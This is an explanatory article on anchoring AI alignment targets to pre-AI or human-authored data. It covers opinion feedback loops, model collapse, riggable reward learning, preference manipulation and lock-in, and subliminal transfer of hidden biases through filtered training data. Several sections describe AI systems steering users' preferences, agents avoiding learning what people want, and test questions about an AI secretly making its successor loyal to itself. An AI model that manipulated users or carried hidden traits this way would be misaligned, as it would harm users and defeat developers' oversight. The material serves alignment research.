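# Anchoring AI Alignment Targets in Human-Written and Pre-AI Data

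## What anchoring means and why it is proposed

Anchoring is a family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on human values. Developers anchor a system by tying the values it learns, or the values they test it against, to human data that is fixed in time or otherwise protected from the influence of AI. Such data might be web pages collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, essays whose authors can prove they wrote them, or a 2017 opinion survey.

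The proposals address the risk that apparent records of human opinion also contain the opinions of earlier AI models. AI systems learn their opinions and moral judgments partly from what people write and partly from how people rate answers, and many of those people now write and rate with AI help.

An *alignment target* is the set of values, preferences or judgments that developers train an AI system to follow or test it against. An *anchor* is the fixed or protected body of data that they tie the target to. *AI influence* is any effect of AI on data, from text a model wrote outright to a human opinion a model helped form.

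### How a language model comes by its values

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they feed it a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They rarely choose the text for the values it expresses, but people argue on the web about abortion, taxes and how to bring up children, and a model that predicts these arguments well has learned a lot about which positions people hold and how common each one is.

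*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first give the model example answers to imitate. After that they collect *preference data*: a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and a pool of raters does this many thousands of times. From these choices developers often build a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

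P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Raters should choose each answer half the time if the scores are equal, and A about 88 per cent of the time if it leads by two points. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The formula has no term for where a rater's preference came from, so a choice copied from a chatbot counts as much as one the rater thought through herself.

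In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues call this training a "layer of manners" on top of capabilities the model already has. They write that paid workers do most of the rating, but that companies with many users also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, or show a user two responses and ask which is better.

The two stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, the main pretraining collection is about four terabytes, the example answers are three gigabytes and the preference pairs are less than one. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They also carried out an *evaluation*, a test of a model's behaviour, by asking models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites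 in seven European countries. One statement, for example, proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement went to the model in 72 variants, 30 times each, because a model's answer can change with the wording. Other evaluations compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents, which makes the survey the alignment target.

Some of the literature uses the term "alignment target" more narrowly. The Meaning Alignment Institute (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, divides the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training a model on it. In the institute's method, a language model interviews the participants, so AI influence could enter before a target exists. Many projects skip the first two steps and use ratings in place of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026)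 criticizes research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values.

### How a model's opinion can pass for a human one

Suppose that people have published 1,000 posts on whether schools should teach with AI, half of them in favour and half against. A language model then writes another 250, all in favour, which are posted under ordinary account names. A developer who collects all the posts for pretraining and assumes that people wrote them will find 60 per cent support, although the people were evenly split. A paid rater then compares two answers to the same question. She is in a hurry, so she asks a chatbot which is better and enters its choice, the answer more favourable to AI, as her own. The reward model now scores enthusiasm for AI in schools slightly higher. The next language model learns this enthusiasm from both the posts and the ratings, and its users publish what it writes.

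The numbers are invented, but researchers have tested parts of the chain. For web text, Ceron and colleagues classified the political stance of documents in the training data of three model families and found that it correlated strongly with the models' stances across eight policy issues (r = 0.88). Most of the models showed this match before any post-training, which suggests that anchoring only the ratings would come too late for some opinions. A correlation over eight issues can't show that the documents caused the stances, though we would expect one if they did.

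*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on ratings. Two copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were trained on the same questions and candidate answers, and only the political make-up of the feedback differed. The copies were then tested on opinion questions that neither had seen in training and on which American partisans disagree widely. They chose different answers 40.9 per cent of the time on average over five runs. This figure is not an estimate of what happens in commercial products, because the contrast between the two groups of raters was deliberately strong and some of the divergence is ordinary variation between training runs. But the experiment shows that raters' opinions can carry over to questions they never rated. Nothing in the procedure would have prevented this if a chatbot had supplied the opinions.

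Neither study follows an opinion from a model to people and back into a later model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this full loop and identifies the error in it as double counting, in which each side mistakes its own views, repeated by the other, for new evidence. Developers treat preference data as an independent source of truth, although the model may already have influenced the people who supplied it. Users similarly treat the model as a neutral third party, although it learned from people like them.

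### Three grades of AI influence

The posts and the copied rating in the example show the crudest kind of influence, where a model produced text or a judgment that appears under a person's name. Two subtler kinds matter as much for anchoring because the available methods handle them much less well.

In the second grade, a person writes and a model edits. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, give the example of a user who drafts a mild post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, presses a button to improve it, and gets back a call to embrace AI for every student. LinkedIn offered a button of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it. To measure the effect, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues had nine language models rewrite human-written texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's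 voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite. The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so it measured changes in the strength of the opinion. Most pairings of model and topic still showed a consistent shift. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic tested except atheism.

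When asked directly, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, but their edits tended to push posts against it. Across all topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction of its edits was only moderate (r = 0.41). A developer therefore can't simply survey a model's opinions to work out how it has changed other people's writing and correct for it.

In the third grade, the person writes every word unaided, but a model has helped shape their view. They may have discussed the question with a chatbot last month or read a search summary written by a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which writing assistants shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing, and Qiu and colleagues list similar findings for search tools and chatbots. The text contains no machine-written sentences to detect. It also isn't clear that the influence should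 be removed, since, as Qiu and colleagues note, it need not be harmful or irreversible, and people change their minds for good reasons too.

Five kinds of anchor recur in the proposals. A *frozen corpus* is a text collection that contains nothing dated after a chosen cutoff. Filtering admits newer text unless a *detector* (a program that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it) flags it or a test finds a *watermark* (a statistical signal that some models place in their output). Proven authorship requires *human provenance*, a documented origin showing that a person produced the text. Verified raters are people whom a developer has checked, and perhaps supervised, so that their judgments are their own. Old surveys and moral judgment datasets record answers people gave before generative AI was widely used. The table lists what each anchor can exclude if it works as its proponents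 intend.

| Anchor | Text a model wrote | Text a model edited | A view a model shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus, cutoff before ChatGPT | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Newer text, filtered | In part | Poorly | No |
| Proven authorship | Yes, if the proof covers the writing itself | Only if it also records the editing | No |
| Verified raters | Yes, if the checks hold | In part, for written answers | No |
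| Old surveys and moral datasets | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The entries say "nearly all" because machine-written text is older than ChatGPT. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have used bots since 2002.

Only the two anchors that rely on a date meet the criterion in the last column. Their drawback is *value staleness*, the gap between the values in old data and those that people hold now. The other three can be kept current, but their checks don't screen out people whose views a chatbot has shaped.

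An anchor free of AI influence can still be politically unbalanced. Ceron and colleagues classified a sample of the Pile, a training dataset from 2020, and found about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Freezing such a dataset would preserve that imbalance.

### The comparison with pre-nuclear steel

The metaphor for preserving old data comes from physics. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and since the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the air has carried radioactive particles that end up in the metal. The traces are harmless in a bridge but can distort a sensitive radiation detector's readings. Physicists therefore looked for steel made before 1945, often from sunken warships, and called it low-background steel.

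On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's public release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald suggested on Twitter that future AI might need training data from before 2022, much as particle detectors need old steel. Pant reports this in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* and adds that several others made the same comparison independently at about that time. John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, helped popularise it. In March 2023 he registered a web domain for a catalogue of sources that predate AI text, but the project drew wide attention only in June 2025, when The Register (2025) and other outlets covered it.

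The comparison is imperfect. Pant points out that a Geiger counter measures radioactivity exactly, whereas AI influence comes in degrees and is hard to detect. He also notes that people still produce original work, while steelmakers have to use today's atmosphere. Fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by more than 95 per cent, according to BBC Science Focus' *Why WWII shipwrecks could soon help solve a cosmic mystery*, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. Model-written text, by contrast, does not decay, and models keep producing more of it.

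McDonald and those who took up the metaphor were worried about data quality. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, asked whether training on AI output would degrade later models, and he already noticed that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were using language models to label data. He left the question open because AI-assisted text might even be better, just as spelling checkers had not obviously harmed anything. The Register also treated the issue as one of model reliability. Burden and colleagues, mostly British and German scholars of law and AI, add a concern about competition, because companies that collected data before 2022 hold a clean supply that newcomers can't get. They discuss human feedback mainly as another advantage of the established companies and say little about whether AI may have altered it.

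Rickard's point about spelling checkers holds for quality but applies poorly to values. If AI-written exercises make a model better at algebra, a test with known answers will show it, and it hardly matters who wrote the exercises. No such test exists for a question like whether schools should teach with AI. If the aim is to follow what people think, their opinions are the only standard, and a polished text that misstates those opinions damages that standard.

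Few authors have taken the worry this far. An early case is *ProgressGym* (2024), which warns that AI systems could reinforce their own values in users across a whole society. It argues that human feedback doesn't prevent this, because today's raters pass on the biases and moral blind spots of their time. A year later, Qiu and colleagues explicitly described a loop in which models learn values from human data, strengthen them in conversation and then absorb them again. Writers seem to have used the steel metaphor mostly for data quality. *ProgressGym* proposes that models learn how moral views change by studying human writing from many periods, rather than holding on to one clean year, on the grounds that any single moment, including 2022, has its own blind spots.

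## How a fixed anchor changes the feedback between AI and human values

When models learn opinions from people and people pick some of them back up from models, a small bias can grow with every round. A fixed anchor limits this growth because part of what the model learns no longer changes with its users' opinions. For the same reason, the anchor also makes the model less responsive to changes of opinion that have nothing to do with AI. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two effects depend on each other.

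### A worked model

Let h(t) be the average human opinion at step t on some question, such as whether schools should teach with AI, and let m(t) be the position an AI system expresses on it. In each step, people use the system, and then developers retrain it.

h(t+1) = h(t) + s(m(t) − h(t)) + d

m(t) = w·a + (1 − w)·h(t) + b

People move a fraction s of the way towards the AI's position at every step. They also change their minds by d for reasons of their own, such as new experience or better arguments. The AI's position mixes the anchor a, which has weight w, with current human opinion, and training adds a constant bias b. Setting a = 0 and putting the second equation into the first gives

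h(t+1) = (1 − s·w)·h(t) + s·b + d

Suppose opinion starts at 0, s = 0.1, b = 0.02, and people have no reasons of their own to change (d = 0). Without an anchor, opinion drifts by 0.002 a step indefinitely. An auditor who compared the AI with current opinion would miss this drift, because the gap between the AI and opinion is 0.02 at every step, however far both have moved.

With an anchor weight of w = 0.5, the anchor's correction grows as opinion moves away from it, and the drift stops at b/w = 0.04. Even at full weight (w = 1), a shift of 0.02 remains, because the anchor keeps the bias b from compounding but doesn't remove it. The pull s affects only how fast opinion reaches the limit.

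If people also change their minds by d = 0.01 a step, they would reach 0.5 after 50 steps without AI. With a fully anchored AI, which keeps repeating the old position, they would stop near 0.12.

| | Opinion at step 50, AI bias only (d = 0) | Opinion at step 50, AI bias and genuine change (d = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.50 |
| AI without an anchor (w = 0) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| AI with a half-weight anchor (w = 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.22 |
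| AI with a full-weight anchor (w = 1) | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A frozen anchor therefore stops runaway drift but also holds back genuine change. In the right-hand column, the AI without an anchor leaves people closest to where they would have gone by themselves. If the bias were ten times larger, however, opinion would reach 1.5 without an anchor and about 0.3 with a full one, so using the anchor would do less damage than having none.

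The harm from a stale anchor also depends on how strongly AI influences people. The general limit is b/w + d/(s·w), and the second term, which measures how far genuine change can get, shrinks as s grows. With s = 0.01 instead of 0.1, opinion under a full anchor still reaches 0.40 by step 50. The harm is therefore small when few people listen to the AI and becomes large as most people come to consult it.

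Developers cannot simply pick a weight that blocks the bias and lets genuine change through. A weight of about 0.08 puts opinion at 0.5 on step 50, but only because two errors cancel at that step. To find that weight, a developer would have to know b and d separately. Without an anchor, developers can see only that opinion moves by 0.012 a step, not that 0.010 of this comes from people and 0.002 from the AI.

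### Targets that an AI system cannot steer

The AI in the worked model isn't trying to change anyone's opinion, but a system that earns more reward when people want things that are easy to provide would have an incentive to change what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, in which an agent learns its *reward function*, the rule that scores its behaviour, while already acting to maximise it.

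Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function that it will learn on average:

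Σ P(history | policy) · E[R | history] is the same for every policy

Here R is the reward function, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the sum runs over all possible histories.

*Uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition. It requires that the right reward function depend only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history)

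The sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions may reveal which world it is in, but each world has its own fixed probabilities for R. The child's question meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then only reveals the answer.

A chess example shows why the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Swapping doesn't change the average learned reward function, which is half for white and half for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does best by swapping and then losing on purpose, because losing is far easier than winning.

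Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked to choose between two careers. The ordinary agent learned never to ask. It stayed undecided, went for the money and expected a score of 4.9, although its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. An agent that could not influence its target went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An agent may therefore do better by its own measure if it avoids finding out what people want.

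A thought experiment in the paper resembles the choice between kinds of anchor. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect its target, just as it can't affect an opinion survey from 2017. If it is told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself, and a survey taken after years of AI use carries the same risk. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the note that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can't influence this target, which still allows for change. In the worked model, it corresponds to the 0.5 that people would have reached without AI.

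The researchers could compute that counterfactual on the grid because they had specified the whole environment, but no one can survey the present population as it would have been without AI. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want an uninfluenceable anchor so have to decide a lot in advance, and they lose some of their ability to correct it later.

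### When the first preferences remain the target

Fixing the alignment target doesn't stop an AI system from changing people's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when a system can change the preferences of the person it serves. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step for reward, and adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and people in different states may score the same event differently.

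A developer then has to decide which version of the person should score each event. Many recommender systems in effect add up the scores the person gives at the time of each event, Σ R_θ(t)(event at t). A frozen anchor resembles scoring every event by the person's initial state, θ(0), which gives Σ R_θ(0)(event at t).

Suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He scores the first exposure at −100, but once converted he scores each further one at +100. If the system counts the scores he gives at the time, the total for converting him is positive from the third exposure onward. If it instead judges every exposure by his initial scores, it leaves him alone, as an advocate of a fixed anchor would hope.

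The result reverses if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences. The best policy under his initial scores is then to keep him there and, if he recovers, to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. How good a fixed target is therefore depends on when someone recorded it. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because a person who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

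A fixed target can also drive people away from the preferences it records. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but never gets round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him, and under his initial preferences it should. But once he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and score every further step at −10. The assistant, still following his initial preferences, would keep encouraging him to pursue an ambition he no longer had. The worked model can't produce this outcome because its AI only pulls people towards its own position.

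Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They liken ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to an objective that counts only the person's final view, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which rewards the model for persuading them. Another objective uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, much like the counterfactual envelope. It avoids locking in people's current preferences, but it forgoes any improvement AI might help them make, and a system that follows it can still steer Derek into poetry. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

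These examples prove that the failures are possible, but not how common they would be with real users. The analysis also assumes that the developer already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the framework to the combined preferences of a society but leave that for later work.

### What model collapse shows about keeping human data

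The closest experimental evidence on retaining human data comes from research on *model collapse*, the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe each generation's training data as a mixture:

next data = α · (new model's output) + β · (previous generation's data) + γ · (original data)

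The shares add up to one, and γ corresponds to the anchor weight w. Shumailov and colleagues set γ to zero for their theorems. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's spread shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Rare cases disappear early because a small sample is likely to miss them.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model trained on text that the previous one had written. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original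 data, there was only minor degradation. The comparison is imperfect because the models that kept some original data also trained for ten passes instead of five.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the web doesn't delete old pages whenever a new model appears. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new model output to everything collected before. For linear regression, they give exact results for the expected error after n generations:

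replacing: error = C · n

accumulating: error = C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ C · π²/6

The constant C depends on the noise in the data, the number of input variables and the sample size. After ten generations, the error is 10C if developers replace the data and about 1.55C if they keep it. If they keep it, the error never exceeds about 1.64C, because generation n supplies only one nth of the accumulated data and its noise is therefore weighted by 1/n² in the squared error.

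Language models with 9 to 125 million parameters followed the same pattern. Their error rose when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the earlier data with model output, and it stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data and added the output to it. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement data was as large as the accumulated dataset, so the volume of data alone doesn't explain the difference. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

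A developer with a limited budget may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this alongside the other two procedures. Models collapsed in every setting when all real data was replaced. They stayed stable when trained on all the accumulated data, even as the share of real data approached zero, and declined gradually when trained on fixed-size samples.

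Other researchers have reached much more pessimistic conclusions. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. They describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because it counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth, so they took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

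Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forms are unlikely under realistic conditions but that some rare cases will be lost. The three reassuring papers aren't fully independent, since Schaeffer co-authored all of them. Their case against the replacement experiments, which they limit to pretraining, is still convincing there because developers do keep old text. A developer who threw out old ratings whenever new ones arrived would be much closer to the procedure that fails.

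One developer's archive also doesn't necessarily protect its model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical study of models that learn from each other, finds that a model collapses if data from a model with no stable source can reach it, directly or through other models. Models fed only by stable sources don't collapse, even if all their training data is synthetic.

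### Why text quality is a poor guide to values

Researchers who study model collapse measure error against the original data. This makes sense for grammar or the appearance of faces. But opinions can change for good reasons, and an AI model that followed such a change perfectly would appear to be getting worse. In the worked model, the whole move from 0 to 0.5 would count as error.

The measure also doesn't depend on who produced the original data. The language experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues began with TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is harmless in a study of stability, but it means the experiments can show only that keeping the starting data preserves what was in it, not what human data in particular contributes.

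Opinions also don't accumulate the way web pages do. Someone who changes her mind about AI in schools usually gives up the old view, and a new survey will record only the new one. In collapse experiments, the models don't affect the supply of real data, so adding fresh human data restores the original distribution. But AI can change the values of the people who supply data on human values, so adding fresh data from them may carry that change into the dataset.

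Average error is also a poor guide to what happens to minority opinions. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in simple models, the time taken to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. If opinions behaved the same way, a view found in 1 per cent of documents would disappear about fifty times sooner than one found in half of them, and the average error might barely change.

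The most serious difference is that a bias in values may push in the same direction every time, whereas the bound of π²/6 holds because each generation's noise is random and averages out to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even in the bell-curve example of Shumailov and colleagues, the distance from the original grows because the centre moves at random, while the shrinking spread is a separate effect. If every generation instead shifts its output by b in the same direction, the formula behind the bound gives a total shift of b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This is about 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred, and it grows without limit.

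The feedback through people makes the problem worse. If developers in the worked model keep the anchor data but let its weight fall to 1/t as other data accumulates, then with d = 0 opinion drifts by about 0.0018 a step, barely less than the 0.002 without any anchor. Keeping old human data in a growing collection may be enough to preserve text quality, but to cap a steady bias in values, developers have to hold the anchor's weight constant as the collection grows. That constant weight also holds back genuine change.

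## Where AI influence enters a model's training

The worked model treated training as a single mixture of data with one anchor weight. In practice, developers often use a different data source for each training stage. A developer who freezes the pretraining text may still get example answers, ratings and test questions from another AI model. What an anchor protects therefore depends on which stage it covers and how much of its effect later stages can undo.

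### Pretraining text

An anchor at this first stage would replace the current web with a frozen or filtered corpus. Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation between training documents and models' political stances. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether training documents affect a different kind of value, namely how a model behaves as an AI assistant.

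Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only what the text contained about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI, which made up roughly 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added model-written documents to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1 per cent of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

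The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

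| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text can clearly shape a model's values, as advocates of a clean corpus assume. But the experiment's lowest scores came from adding AI-written text, which complicates the case for excluding it, and a corpus frozen in 2022 would preserve decades of human stories about rogue machines. The experiment also varied what the text was about rather than who wrote it, so it doesn't show whether human authorship itself matters.

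### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues put all four versions through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. Even the version trained on text about badly behaved AI chose it less often than the ordinary one. A text's effect before post-training therefore does not reliably predict its effect afterwards.

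In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. The finished model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they spread about ten times as many examples throughout. A developer could therefore keep a corpus clean for 99 per cent of the run and still change the model's behaviour considerably in the last 1 per cent. However, the models were small, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning or AI feedback based on written principles, both of which are now common at large laboratories.

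*Alignment midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model trains on documents about desired values. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how well its effects last. In their fictional setting, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

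The 2 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the other 98 per cent did not favour either motive. But much real post-training data is probably just as irrelevant to a given moral question, so a few AI-written answers that do bear on it could outweigh a large, clean corpus.

Later training on unrelated material can weaken a value that a model has already learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

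Large laboratories have also reported mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic researchers wrote in May 2026 that the effects of training on documents about the company's written principles can persist through reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that midtraining effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason, and they found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

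Some researchers nevertheless argue that pretraining fixes certain values permanently. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to shift ten values, such as tradition and security, in two small models. They used prompts, step-by-step reasoning and further training, and classed a value as locked in pretraining if none of these moved it far enough. Of the 20 cases, only tradition in Qwen2.5-7B met this criterion, and prompts alone were enough in 12. They didn't retrain any model from scratch to check whether different pretraining text would have moved the locked value. On this evidence, later stages can preserve or overwrite the values a model gets from a clean pretraining corpus, so anchoring pretraining alone gives weak protection.

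### Example answers and subliminal learning

Developers commonly train one model on answers written by another, a practice called *distillation*. An anchor would replace these with answers that people demonstrably wrote. Even if reviewers remove every model-written answer that expresses an unwanted opinion, the remaining answers may still pass on unwanted traits. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even if the output has no visible connection with the trait, a phenomenon called *subliminal learning*.

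Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. When the animal was a wolf, the student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

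Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction:

v = average of (activity with the instruction − activity with a neutral instruction)

The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, this shift makes it favor the animal. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activity while it was writing, the effect almost vanished. Other models represent the animal differently, so training on the same numbers affects them much less.

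Experiments with different pairs of models roughly fit this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used models with 160 million parameters and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent did, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. This fell to 19 per cent, with a median gain of 0.8 points, when the two had different starting parameters and were trained on their text in a different order. A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger.

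Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by learning from a teacher model's answers to unrelated questions. In the most successful set-up, its accuracy rose from about 27 per cent to 59.8 per cent. A student from a different model family scored 9.5 per cent, practically the same as its comparison model's 9.3 per cent.

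It is unclear how often this happens in commercial training. Nief and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it mostly disappeared when the standing instruction at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, but in a much smaller model.

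Traits may spread more widely through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) builds on experiments by Draganov and colleagues, who gave a teacher model a bias towards a subject such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, had it write concise answers to general questions, and removed every explicit reference to the subject from the answers. The bias still passed between model families, and neither word filters nor AI reviewers could reliably remove it, even when told what to look for.

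Jürß and Liò had more success by averaging over a whole dataset. They took the average numerical representation of the suspect answers, subtracted that of unbiased answers to the same questions, and looked for words close to the difference. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the subject of the bias when they knew which model had written the answers and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

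These results support filtering by origin over filtering by content. Each answer looks harmless by itself, so a content filter has little to detect. With a record of who or what wrote the answers, a developer can identify the risky ones, and even the method of Jürß and Liò works best with that record. The developer's own model family is the most important origin to track, because an earlier version is the most likely to share a base model with the new one. Excluding that family's answers should remove much of the risk and would be less burdensome than requiring human authorship throughout, although it would not stop biases that pass between families in ordinary prose.

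### Preference data and AI judges

At the rating stage, an anchor would replace current ratings with older ones or with judgments from verified people. Even if no rater consults a chatbot, a model can affect the result by selecting the data. Jürß and Liò describe an experiment in which Aden-Ali and colleagues filtered a general preference dataset, keeping only the pairs in which a biased model favoured the winning answer more strongly than an unbiased model did. A model trained on these pairs picked up the bias. Verifying that a person made each choice therefore doesn't rule out AI influence if a model selected which choices to keep.

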